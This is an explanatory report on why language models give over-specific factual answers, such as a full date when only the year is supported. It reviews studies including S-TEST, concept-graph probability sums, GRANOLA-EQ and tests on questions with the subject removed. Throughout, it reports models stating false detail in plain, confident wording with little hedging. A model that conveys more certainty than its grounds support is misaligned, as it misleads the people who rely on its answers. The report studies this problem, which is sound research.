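# Why language models favour highly specific answers over correct ones

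## What it means for an answer to be too specific

Large language models are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a model cannot reliably produce the exact answer to a factual question, it often gives an exact answer anyway. For example, it may give a full date when only the year is reliable, or a city when only the country is. The extra detail is often false, and the wording usually gives the reader no sign of this.

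One example is a question about when the film director David Lean died. He died on April 16, 1991, but Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave the date as April 20. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, also drew 20 separate answers to the same question from the model. All 20 placed the death in April 1991, but no single day appeared in 16 or more of them. The answers agreed enough to support the month but not the day, and "April 1991" would have been both true and useful. Ellinger and Groh chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

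Older models did the same. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 in December 2023 when Mark Bils was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so these three answers had the right year but the wrong day and month.

### How a model produces an answer

Without a search tool, a model cannot look up a date in a record. It reads the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In a simplified example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Together, these probabilities are the output distribution. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and computes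 a new distribution for the next position. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model may produce "Charles" and then "Darwin", the most likely token after "Charles".

The two main ways to pick a token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the example above continues with "all" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up in about 44 draws out of 100. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw less random. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. A single greedy answer doesn't show how widely the alternatives are spread. Ellinger and Groh used greedy decoding for the answers they scored and sampling at temperature 1 for the 20 answers they compared.

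Training also affects what the probabilities mean. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with suitable responses, so that it answers as an assistant, and developers commonly add a stage that rewards the responses people prefer. Wagner and Abend (2025) illustrate the consequence in *Express Your Doubts* with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained on faithful reports of the tosses should give "heads" a probability of 0.6, but a model whose task is to call the next toss correctly should give it a probability of 1, because that call is right most often. Only the first number is the chance of heads, and written text is rarely a faithful record of how often things happen. The probability that a model will output a claim is therefore not necessarily the probability that the claim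 is true.

### Granularity and the chance of being right

Granularity is the level of detail of an answer. The date "14 March 1879" implies the less detailed answers March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century, and a program can work these out from the date alone. Places also have levels of detail, such as city, region, country and continent, but a program needs an outside source to place Munich in Bavaria. For other facts, the levels are less regular. In the dataset that Yona, Aharoni and Geva built, the acceptable answers to a question about who wrote *The Adding Machine* run from "Elmer Rice" through "an American playwright" to "a playwright". People do not always agree about granularity. Two annotators compared the granularity of 200 pairs of answers for Ellinger and Groh, and chose the same label for 68% of them.

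One piece of logic holds on every ladder. Let F be a finer answer and C a coarser answer that F implies. Whenever F is true, C is true as well, and C may also be true when F is false. Hence

P(C) = P(F) + P(C is true and F is false) ≥ P(F).

If a specific answer F implies a more general answer C, then C is at least as probable as F. The two are equally probable only if there is no chance that C is true and F is false.

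An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Someone asks a model for a person's birthplace, and its probability divides as follows:

| Birthplace | Probability |
|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.25 |
| Brisbane | 0.20 |
| Auckland | 0.10 |
| Places elsewhere, outside Australia and New Zealand | 0.15 |

If the model is calibrated, its confidence matches how often it is right, so 30% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.30 are correct. Melbourne, the most likely city, is therefore right 30% of the time. "Australia" is right whenever the true answer is Melbourne, Sydney or Brisbane, which is 30% + 25% + 20% = 75% of the time.

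The 0.75 is the probability that "Australia" is a true answer. The probability that the model outputs the word "Australia" could be close to zero if the model nearly always answers such questions with a city. Greedy decoding would then give "Melbourne", even though places in Australia have three quarters of the probability. Each figure in the table also has to include every wording of the same answer. Wagner and Abend give the example of "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", which describe the same event and split its probability.

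Real models show gaps of a similar size. Ellinger and Groh tested four models on the birth and death dates of prominent people, counting a coarser answer as correct if it was true. Ministral 3 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, scored 38.36%. When they cut its answers down to the year, its score rose to 74.53%. The same cut raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 50.00% to 83.33%. Both scores rose because many of the answers first counted as errors contained the right year.

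### Why the broadest answer is not the best one

A good answer has to be informative as well as correct. If only correctness mattered, a model should answer every question about a person's birthplace with "Earth". Yona, Aharoni and Geva call such an answer trivial, because anyone could produce it from the question with the person's name blanked out.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described this tension in ordinary conversation. He proposed that speakers generally follow certain maxims and expect others to do the same. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires. Under the maxim of quality, a speaker should try to say what is true, and in particular should not say "that for which you lack adequate evidence".

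Giving enough information can conflict with saying only what one has evidence for. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this is less informative than the trip requires, but naming a town would mean saying something without evidence. The listener concludes that the speaker does not know which town it is. The coarse answer thus conveys both the region and the limit of the speaker's knowledge.

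In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) name the move from a specific answer to a more general one after the philosopher Paul Grice. Their example is the cyclist Allan Peiper, who comes from the Australian state of Victoria. If the question is where he comes from, "Victoria" is specific and true, "Australia" is less specific but still true, and "a place" is true but almost useless. They therefore judge how specific an answer is separately from whether it is true.

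How far to fall back to a more general answer depends on what the answer is for. "Australia" is enough for someone deciding which country's archives to search, but not for someone who wants to visit the house. It also depends on how much harm a wrong detail does compared with a missing one, which scoring rules deal with. Grice tentatively suggested a second maxim of quantity, against giving more information than the exchange requires, but doubted whether it was needed. An answer can break that maxim and still be well founded, as when someone who asks for a year gets the correct date and hour. In this report, an answer is too specific when its detail goes beyond the grounds for it, whether or not the listener wanted that detail.

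For a model, "grounds" needs a measurable definition. Ellinger and Groh treat a model as having grounds for the most specific value that at least 16 of 20 sampled answers share. This 80% cut-off is a choice, and it can change the result. In the birthplace example, "Australia" has 75% agreement, so it would narrowly fail at 80% but pass at 70%, a threshold they also examined. "Melbourne", at 30%, would fail at both.

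### Over-specific, hallucinated, overconfident or simply wrong

Suppose the model in the birthplace example answers "Melbourne". In 30% of such cases the answer is correct, but it is still over-specific because the model had little support for Melbourne over Sydney or Brisbane. In another 45%, the person was born in Sydney or Brisbane. This is an over-specific error, since "Australia" would have been correct. In the remaining 25%, the person was born in Auckland or somewhere farther away, so the country is wrong too, and no broader answer would be both true and useful.

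A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Over-specific errors are one kind of hallucination. For example, Gemma gave the right month and year for David Lean's death but the wrong day. Other hallucinations don't involve too much detail, such as when a model answers "Australia" for someone from Toronto and gets even the country wrong.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes narrowing the term "hallucination" to confident errors, meaning incorrect information given without an appropriate qualification. Under this definition, "Lean died on April 20, 1991" is still a hallucination, while "I am not sure of the day, but it may have been April 20, 1991" is a mistaken hypothesis that the reader knows to check.

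An answer is overconfident when it is stated with more confidence than its chance of being right justifies, and even a broad answer can be. "The birthplace is certainly Australia" is overconfident if the chance of Australia is 75%. "My best guess is Melbourne, at about 30%" is more specific but doesn't overstate anything.

Most over-specific answers convey confidence without a word such as "certainly". Grice's account explains why. He observes that when speakers are less specific than one might expect, listeners tend to assume that they are not in a position to be specific. Conversely, a listener who assumes that speakers have evidence for what they say will take an exact day as a sign that the speaker knows the day. In an example from Yona, Aharoni and Geva, a parent asked for a child's date of birth gives the full date, a person asked about a half-familiar celebrity might give only the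 year or the decade, and someone who has never heard of the celebrity admits it. Experiments on how people choose their level of detail can test this picture. To the extent that it holds, readers will take "April 20, 1991" as the answer of someone who knows the date.

Adding "probably" only partly helps. Ellinger and Groh point out that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves unclear whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. Answering only "1879" makes clear that the model is confident about the year but not the month or day.

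### What calibration and abstention leave unsolved

A well-calibrated model can still give over-specific answers. The model in the birthplace example is calibrated for both the city and the country, but it can answer "Melbourne" anyway. The fault is in its choice of answer, and its probabilities may be sound.

Calibration also does not show which particular answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias give the example of a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but lacks what they call discrimination, because its confidence does not distinguish true answers from false ones.

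A model can avoid errors by abstaining, for example by responding "I don't know", but if its confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly, it will also withhold many correct ones. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a well-calibrated model answers 25% of questions wrongly, and its confidence separates right from wrong answers about as well as published methods do for real models. Reducing its error rate to 5% means also withholding 52% of its correct answers. Abstaining withholds partial knowledge too. In the birthplace example, it would avoid every error but leave out the country as well as the city.

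A coarser answer that keeps only what the model's samples agree on can still be wrong. Asked when the chemist Harold Urey was born, Gemma 4 31B answered January 29, 1898, and all 20 of the samples that Ellinger and Groh drew gave the year 1898. Urey was born on April 29, 1893. "The 1890s" would have been correct, but nothing in the samples indicated that the answer should be that coarse. Yona, Geva and Matias call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them.

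## What output probabilities show about detail and correctness

Drawing 20 answers from a model, as Ellinger and Groh did, gives a rough picture of its output distribution. With an open model, researchers can read the probabilities directly. They can compare the probability of a specific answer with that of a general one, even when the model would output neither.

Two research groups tested the same five models on the same fill-in sentences. One found a slight preference for specific answers, and the other found a strong preference. The results differ mostly because the groups compared different words.

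### One specific answer against one general answer

*Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) introduces S-TEST, a benchmark of sentences with a missing word, such as "Toronto is located in …". Each sentence has one specific and one general answer, here "Ontario" and "Canada", and both are true.

The pairs come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wikidata places Toronto in Ontario and Ontario in Canada, so Toronto is also in Canada. Ontario is one step from Toronto and Canada is two, which makes Ontario the more specific answer. When several chains connect two entries, a program averages their lengths, and it keeps only pairs of answers whose distances differ by at least one step. This gave 5,000 sentences each about birthplaces, occupations, locations and subclasses (a tracking ship is a vessel, and also a vehicle), plus 628 about parts and wholes. People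 who judged 400 of the pairs agreed with the dataset 97% of the time about which answer was more specific.

The score is a simple count:

specificity = (sentences where P(specific answer) > P(general answer)) / (all sentences)

A score of 50% means no preference. Huang and colleagues tested five base models: two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and GPT-2. BERT and RoBERTa fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. GPT-2 works from left to right, as today's chatbots do, and uses only the words before the gap.

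Averaged over the five kinds of sentence, the scores ran from 57% for GPT-2 to 63% for BERT-Base, but they varied widely between kinds. RoBERTa-Large chose the specific answer in 81% of the subclass sentences but only 42% of the birthplace sentences. No model reached 50% on locations. The models tended to score high and low on the same kinds of sentence, and the average correlation between models was 0.80. Much of the result therefore depends on the kind of sentence.

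A high score on S-TEST is not a fault, since "Ontario" is as true as "Canada". Huang and colleagues treat the specific answer as better because the general answer follows from it. Anyone who knows that J. K. Rowling was born in the town of Yate can work out the county and the country. S-TEST measures a preference for detail among true answers, so it cannot show whether a model favours detail over correctness.

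The count also ignores the size of the gap. Probabilities of 0.002 for "Ontario" and 0.001 for "Canada" count the same as 0.6 and 0.1, though in the first case the model would probably output some third word. S-TEST includes only single-token answers, so it contains no full dates. Huang and colleagues leave the comparison of "1961" with "1960s" for future work.

### What a score near 50% can hide

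Specific place names are usually rarer words than general ones. Huang and colleagues tried a rule that ignores meaning and always picks the rarer of two words. It picked the specific answer in 95% of the location pairs and 86% of the birthplace pairs, but in only about half of the other pairs. A model that favoured common words would therefore rarely choose the specific answer for places, whatever it had learned about them.

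They also measured how much the sentence alone contributes by hiding the subject as well as the answer. GPT-2 preferred the specific place in 11% of the location pairs without a subject and in 48% with one. For RoBERTa-Large, the figures were 4% and 43%. Naming the subject therefore had a large effect, but both models still preferred the specific place in fewer than half the pairs. They attribute the low rates without a subject to the general place collecting the probability of the many specific places inside it. "Canada" can complete the sentence for every Canadian town, but "Ontario" only for some.

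Occupations showed a different pattern. BERT-Large gave the specific profession a higher probability in 79% of pairs with the subject hidden and 72% with it visible, so the wording of the sentence favours detail even without any information about the person.

The same difficulty affects newer models. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria", measuring the probability each model assigned to "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". These probabilities matched people's ratings of the statements less well than the models' answers to direct questions did. The researchers suggest this is because probabilities also reflect how common and how long the words are, and how often people write such statements. Earlier studies cited in the paper often found probabilities more reliable than answers to prompts,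 so neither method is reliable by default.

Small changes in wording can also shift the score a lot. Huang and colleagues extended "John G. Bennett was born in …" with "which is located in …", a cue that the first gap needs a place inside another place. RoBERTa-Large's preference for the specific birthplace rose from 42% to 89%. GPT-2 cannot use this cue, because it reads only the text before the gap, but placing ten worked examples with specific answers before the question raised its score on birthplaces from 60% to 81%. Neither change involved any training. The level of detail these models favour therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a single score for a model can mislead.

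### Adding probabilities up a concept graph

Two words are also a small sample of a model's possible outputs. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the pair with a concept graph, which links specific concepts to the more general ones that contain them. Except where the text names the preprint, the figures below come from the final version (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at CHI, a human–computer interaction conference.

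The method has three steps:

1. Build the graph. The researchers look up each specific S-TEST answer in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. If a word has several senses, they choose the right one by hand. They then add every concept above and below it. Some links mean "is a kind of", as with painter and artist, and others mean "is part of", as with a province and its country. The occupation graph has more than 1,500 concepts on nine levels.
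2. Attach the probabilities. They read the model's probability for every word in its vocabulary and assign it to the matching concept. A concept that matches no word in the vocabulary gets zero.
3. Add upwards. Starting from the most specific concepts, each concept passes its total to the concepts above it.

In plain notation:

total(concept) = P(its own word) + sum of total(child) over all its children

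The total for "artist" is thus the probability of the word "artist" plus the probabilities of "painter", "photographer" and every other kind of artist in the graph. The 75% for "Australia" in the birthplace example came from the same kind of addition, but here the graph determines which answers to add together.

Like the word probabilities they add up, the totals do not necessarily equal the chance that the answer is true. The procedure printed in the preprint can also count a probability twice, because a concept can have more than one parent in WordNet. For example, if a profession sits under both "musician" and "performer", and both of these sit under "artist", the profession's probability would be added to "artist" once through each.

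One example asks for the profession of a subject named Push Button, and the correct answer is "composer". The model spread its probability over several professions, none of them dominant, and its most likely answer was wrong. Boggust and colleagues give that answer as "photographer" in one passage and "magician" in another, but their argument is the same either way. A benchmark that accepts only "composer" and its synonyms would mark either answer wrong. After the upward addition, most of the probability sat under "artist", which is true of a composer. Boggust and colleagues write that all of it went to kinds of artist, but this can only be approximately true, because a language model gives every word in its vocabulary some probability.

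This is an over-specific error because the model's probabilities supported "artist" but its top-ranked answer was a narrower, false word. Three language-model researchers who explored the results with Boggust and colleagues noticed many such cases, in which small probabilities on specific answers added up to substantial support for a general one. One of them, P1 in the paper, had seen the same thing elsewhere and said that "when a model is not confident, it will still produce a very specific answer". P1 added that repeated samples then give different answers, and suggested outputting the most specific concept whose total probability passes a chosen threshold. The paper presents the Push Button case as an illustration and gives no count of how many prompts behave this way.

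### Three measures on the graph

Abstraction match asks how much of a model's uncertainty disappears when one moves up to a more general level. It uses entropy, a standard measure of how widely probability is spread:

H = −sum of (v × log₂ v) over all concepts at one level

Here v is a concept's total. H is zero when a single concept has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The preprint, which calls this measure uncertainty alignment, averages the change over all prompts:

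change = average of (H at the general level − H at the specific level)

A large fall in entropy when answers are grouped into broader categories means that most of the model's uncertainty was between concepts that people also group together. In the birthplace example, with "places elsewhere" treated as one entry, the entropy is 2.23 bits for cities and 1.05 bits for countries, so grouping cities by country removes about half of the uncertainty.

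Subgraph preference compares two sets of concepts, A and B:

preference for A over B = (prompts where the largest value in A > the largest value in B) / (all prompts)

When each set contains one word, this is the S-TEST score. For the language models, Boggust and colleagues calculated it from each word's own probability, without adding probabilities upward. The scores below therefore show which single word is more probable, whereas the Push Button example depends on sums.

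Concept co-confusion measures how often a model gives probability to two concepts on the same prompt:

co-confusion of a and b = average of H(v of a, v of b) / H(0.5, 0.5)

The measure reaches 1 if the model splits its probability evenly between two concepts on every prompt, and it is 0 if one concept always gets all of it. A high value is expected for a concept and its parent, but is more interesting for two concepts that are far apart in the graph.

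### Any specific answer against any general answer

Boggust and colleagues first repeated the S-TEST comparison and got the same scores. They then widened both sides of the comparison into sets of answers. The specific set holds the labelled specific answer and everything below it in the graph, and the general set holds everything above that answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts in which the specific set won.

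| Model | Occupation: one pair | Occupation: whole sets | Location: one pair | Location: whole sets | Birthplace: one pair | Birthplace: whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 70.46 | 79.01 | 49.09 | 95.91 | 60.68 | 99.92 |
| BERT-Large | 71.76 | 82.40 | 42.36 | 97.04 | 56.52 | 99.67 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 61.80 | 78.97 | 49.99 | 97.59 | 54.48 | 100.00 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 71.44 | 82.38 | 43.28 | 97.85 | 42.16 | 99.89 |
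| GPT-2 | 57.28 | 51.92 | 48.25 | 44.89 | 59.72 | 98.45 |

BERT and RoBERTa's preference for detail went from slight to strong, between 79% and 100%. Boggust and colleagues conclude that comparing only two answers was too strict and underestimated how much language models favour detail.

The new scores also have a weakness. They compare only the highest probability in each set, so a set with more words has more chances to win. If a model had no preference and each word's probability were drawn independently from the same distribution, a specific set of m words would beat a general set of k words with probability m / (m + k). That is 50% for sets of equal size and 80% when there are four specific words for every general one, about what BERT and RoBERTa score on occupations.

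Real probabilities are not independent draws, and the advantage can also go to the general set, which is the larger one when a profession is at the bottom of the graph and has nothing below it. The results table gives no set sizes, so a reader cannot tell what score a model that favoured neither set would get. Comparing sums would not solve this, because a larger set has more terms to add. A fairer test would compare each score with the score from random sets of the same sizes.

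The results for places may also be weak evidence that the model favours detail. RoBERTa-Large gave the specific birthplace more probability than the general one in 42% of prompts, but its specific set won in almost 100%. If both figures cover the same prompts, the specific set won in at least 57% of them even though the specific answer did not beat the general one. Either a still more specific place, such as a district of London, had a higher probability than "England", or "England" was missing from the general set. The paper does not separate these two cases, but it does warn that WordNet is an incomplete source for places and leaves out many towns. If general place names were often missing, the general set would consist largely of words such as "region", which hardly anyone would write after "was born in", so the specific set could win even if the model did not favour detail.

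The occupation scores rose by much less, from 72% to 82% for BERT-Large, and they are easier to believe. But the specific set can still include false answers, because everything above the right answer is also true, while terms below it may not be. If the right answer is "musician", the words below it include "guitarist" and "drummer", and usually at least one of those is false. A preference for "guitarist" over "artist" could be justified detail or an over-specific error, and the score counts both the same way. The score also leaves out mistakes like the one in the Push Button case, because "photographer" is neither above nor below "composer".

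GPT-2 barely favoured specific occupations (52%) and slightly favoured general locations (45% for the specific answer). It is the most similar of the five models to current chatbots because it is the only one that generates text from left to right, yet the strong claim that language models favour specific answers fits it worst. However, the comparison is uneven because GPT-2 has less context. For "Jenny Burton is a … by profession", BERT uses the words "by profession" and the end of the sentence, while GPT-2 has only "Jenny Burton is a", which could continue with almost anything.

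GPT-2's location score also fell from 67% in the preprint to 45% in the final version, while every other score in this comparison changed by less than two percentage points. The drop may be due to a change in how the researchers drew the sets. The preprint describes them as the answer and its children, compared with its parents, while the final version describes them as the answer and all its descendants, compared with all its ancestors.

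All five models date from 2019 or earlier, and none had instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues called them comparatively small and urged tests on larger models. The percentages in the table are therefore poor estimates for a current assistant, but they show that a weak preference can become a strong one depending on which words are compared.

### How often a true answer comes first

A third comparison bears more directly on correctness. Boggust and colleagues split the words in the task's graph into two sets. The first contains the right answer and every answer above or below it, and the second contains the rest. For the painter Enrico Castellani, the first set includes "painter" and "artist", and the second includes professions unrelated to painting.

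For most prompts, a wrong word had a higher probability than every word the researchers counted as correct, at any level of detail. A correct word had the highest probability in 0.7% to 17% of the occupation prompts, 13% to 27% of the location prompts and 20% to 26% of the birthplace prompts.

The second set is far larger, but this matters less here because a model that picks its most probable word also chooses among the words in both sets. If the first set wins, the most probable word in the graph counts as correct. The score is therefore a lenient measure of accuracy for greedy decoding, limited to words about the task. It is slightly too lenient because words below the right answer in the graph count as correct even when they are false.

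These low scores do not show that a bias toward detail caused the errors. The top answer might be a specific profession, such as "lawyer", or a general one, such as "scientist". The models may also have lacked information about the person. To find out how many errors were over-specific, one would need to count how often a true and still useful general concept held most of the probability when the top answer was wrong. The published table for the language models does not include that count.

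Boggust and colleagues examined something similar in an image classifier, a small network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. Its uncertainty was confined to one class or one broader category in nearly half of its decisions, but in only 18% of its mistakes. About half of the mistakes involved four or more separate concepts, so an answer one level broader would not have helped much. For birth and death dates, by contrast, cutting answers down to the year corrected more than half of Ministral's and Gemma's errors. The share of errors that a coarser answer can correct seems to vary a great deal with the task, and the image result gives little reason to assume that coarser answers would correct most of language models' errors about professions.

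Accuracy was not consistently related to preference for detail either. On occupations, GPT-2 had the weakest preference for specific answers and was the least likely to have the right profession among its ten most probable words (16% of prompts). Yet it had the highest share of prompts in which a correct word ranked above the other occupation words (17%). BERT-Base, by contrast, had the right profession among its ten most probable words in 28% of prompts, but ranked a correct word above the other occupation words in only 0.7%. In many prompts, its right answer was near the top but below another word.

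### Words that attract probability whatever the name

One possible reason is that some words receive probability no matter whom the sentence is about. Another of the three researchers, P3, found that the concept "professional" received some probability in all 4,994 occupation prompts. Boggust and colleagues call this over-reliance on a concept. P3 suspected the training text was responsible, because people often write that someone "is a professional" without naming an occupation.

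The count of 4,994 is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary some probability on every prompt, so any word could reach the same count unless the researchers set a minimum probability. Adding probabilities upward through the graph also gives "professional" the probability of every kind of professional below it, so a high total could come entirely from specific professions. Comparing the average probability of the word "professional" alone with that of other general words, such as "worker", would give better evidence.

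P2, who like P1 specialises in measuring specificity, looked for unrelated professions that often received probability together. One pair was journalist and photographer, which seemed reasonable because the two jobs often go together. Another was lawyer and painter, which was surprising. P1 thought such pairings must come from the training data and might recur in other models trained on the same text. P2 believed they could cause hallucinations and wanted to confirm that the data contained them. The paper reports no such check, so the link to the training data remains a hypothesis.

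Another, simpler explanation is that a model with little information about a name may fall back on professions that are common in general, which could include both lawyer and painter. Both would then receive probability on many prompts, even if nothing in the training text connected them and the model did not treat them as similar. The co-confusion formula does not distinguish between these explanations, because it uses only the probability each concept receives. One way to separate them would be to hide the names, as Huang and colleagues did, and check whether the probabilities of lawyer and painter still rise together.

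## How models answer factual questions they are unsure of

The base models in S-TEST filled in a blank with a single word. An assistant such as ChatGPT answers in its own words, so it can give "1961" instead of a full date, or say that it doesn't know. It is hard to tell from ordinary tests whether it does either, because most answer keys accept only one level of detail and count everything else as wrong.

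### Answer keys with several levels of detail

The expected answer to "Who is the author of *The Golden Gate*?" is the thriller writer Alistair MacLean. A model that replies "a Scottish novelist" is also right, but an ordinary answer key scores that reply zero, the same as a wrong name. Yona, Aharoni and Geva designed GRANOLA QA (for "granularity of labels") to distinguish such replies from wrong ones, and used it to build a dataset, GRANOLA-EQ. Ellinger and Groh quote the dataset's answer key for this question, which runs from "Alistair MacLean" through "a Scottish novelist" to "a novelist".

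The questions came from an older dataset, EntityQuestions, whose makers had put facts from Wikidata into templates such as "Who is the author of …?". Yona, Aharoni and Geva dropped the templates whose answers are already broad, such as the continent of a country, and kept 16. For each question they looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the subject and of the answer. The description of the poet Michael Madhusudan Dutta, for example, is "Bengali poet and dramatist". They gave the question, the answer and the descriptions to PaLM 2-L, the large version of a Google model from 2023, which wrote a list of answers from most to least specific. They instructed it to stop before trivial answers such as "a person". The dataset has 12,452 questions, and about 60% have three acceptable answers.

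This automatic procedure makes mistakes. About 30% of the names matched several Wikidata entries. "Berlin", for example, could be the German capital or a place in Massachusetts, Maryland or Ohio. The researchers took the entry with the lowest number, had a language model check whether its description fitted the question, and removed 1,409 questions that failed. They then checked 124 of the remaining questions by hand. Every answer was factually correct, but 6% of the examples included an uninformative one, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer. In another 9%, the answers were in the wrong order, with "a public university" ahead of "a public university in Utah".

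Each reply gets two scores. A program goes down the list from the finest answer and stops at the first one that shares enough words with the reply. If that happens at level i, then

accuracy = 1

informativeness = exp(−λ × (i − 1))

If nothing matches, both scores are zero. λ sets how quickly the credit falls as answers get broader. With λ = 0.5, an illustrative value, "Alistair MacLean" earns 1.00 for informativeness, "a Scottish novelist" 0.61 and "a novelist" 0.37. "I don't know" earns zero for informativeness, the same as a wrong name, but is excluded from the accuracy calculation.

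Matching by shared words is a crude way to measure how specific a reply is. For the question of where Tilly Armstrong died, the expected answer is Carshalton, in south London. The reply "London" matched the listed answer "London Borough of Sutton", which is a smaller place, so the reply was scored as more specific than it was.

### How much an ordinary key hides

With greedy decoding, 49.5% of PaLM 2-L's answers matched the original key. Another 5.6% matched only the broader answers that the researchers had added. Scoring against the original key alone would have counted these as errors and understated the model's accuracy.

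The broader answers in the key raise a model's score only if the model gives them. If a person was born in Sydney and the model answers "Melbourne", it gets no credit for "Australia", because the two answers share no words. The small gap can therefore mean either that the model had rarely learned the broader fact, or that it had learned it but gave a wrong specific answer instead.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva separated these explanations with DRAG, a decoding method that samples several answers and replaces them with the most specific answer consistent with all of them. The gap between the two keys then grew to nearly 20 points. For PaLM 2-M, the medium-sized version, broad correct answers rose from about 5% to 20% of replies, and errors fell from 50% to 35–37%. In many cases where the model's single greedy answer was wrong, its samples contained a correct broader answer.

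Some of the new broad answers replaced answers that were already correct and fully specific. The share of fully specific correct answers, calculated by subtraction, fell from about 45% to about 37%.

When the prompt allowed PaLM 2-M to reply "IDK", its errors fell by about as much as with DRAG, but it declined around 20% of the questions. It still gave a broad correct answer only about 5% of the time, so it mostly either answered specifically or didn't answer.

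The gap was widest for obscure subjects. Yona, Aharoni and Geva sorted the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. As subjects became rarer, PaLM 2-L's accuracy with DRAG fell steeply on the ordinary answer key but flattened out on the key with several levels of detail. They conclude that the model knows something about even very rare subjects, but in less detail.

Guessing could explain part of this. As they acknowledge, someone with a Russian-sounding name was quite possibly born in Russia, so a model can answer "Russia" from the name alone. Guessing the city is much harder. One could test this by asking the model where invented people with similar names were born and counting how often it gives the country the name suggests.

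BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, could not replace the detailed key. It compares a reply with the original answer, and it barely distinguished replies that matched only a broader answer (0.28 on average) from replies that were wrong at every level (0.26). Replies that matched the original averaged 0.83.

PaLM 2 is an old model, but Ellinger and Groh's results on dates suggest the same for recent open models. Many of Gemma 4 31B's wrong dates contained the right year, so giving only the year would have been correct.

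### Questions with the subject taken out

The questions in GRANOLA-EQ are complete, and any uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, but a model can also be unsure because the question is incomplete. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing that each one was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and the answer key stayed the same. In May 2026 they put both versions to five open models: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They set the temperature to 0 and turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting.

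| Outcome, all five models | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or gave no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the subject was missing from a question, the models still answered 66.3% of the time, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to the complete questions. Wrong answers as a share of all questions fell slightly, because the models asked for the missing information about a third of the time.

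In 469 cases, a model answered both the complete and the shortened version of the same question. It was right on only the complete version in 97 of these cases and on only the shortened version in 20, so the higher error rate does not come only from a change in which questions the models answered. The effect varied between models. Gemma 3's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, but Nemotron's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%. Some of the shortened questions still narrow the answer down a good deal, which helps explain how the models got almost half of the shortened questions right.

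Readers had little warning that an answer might be wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. Across complete and shortened questions, 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might", compared with 11.1% of correct answers, so hedging was only a weak sign of error.

Sadi and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well hedging distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. Hedging scored 0.56. Wrong answers carried a hedge 27.3% of the time when the question was shortened and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

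The figure of 75.3% is probably a little too high, because it counts some weakly hedged answers as unhedged. The raters used three levels of certainty, and the middle one, which counted as unhedged, covered both plain statements and statements with a weak hedge such as "likely". Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely", so the typical wrong answer was a plain statement.

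Two features of the study may also have affected how often the models answered. Before every question, the models received a system prompt, an instruction to "answer the following question accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking for more information. Fourteen of the questions also referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. Excluding these questions raised the error rate from 34.1% to 48.8%, so the main result holds.

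Both raters at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and because they made the same mistake, their agreement looked high. Sadi and colleagues found the problem in a later check and relabelled 247 replies. A benchmark that counts only correct answers has a similar flaw by design, since it gives a sensible question the same score as an invented answer.

Filling in a missing subject is like giving too specific an answer, because in both cases the model commits to one of several possible answers as though it were the only one. But a broader answer doesn't help when the subject is missing. Until the person asking explains which chief they mean, the model has no grounds for naming a tribe, a region or even a continent, so it should ask. If the question is complete but the model only half knows the fact, the person asking can't help, and the model can instead give the part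 it knows. The answer key in *Wrong with Confidence* also has only one level of detail, so the scores don't show whether a broader answer would have been true when the model's answer was wrong.

### Right, wrong and withheld answers in current models

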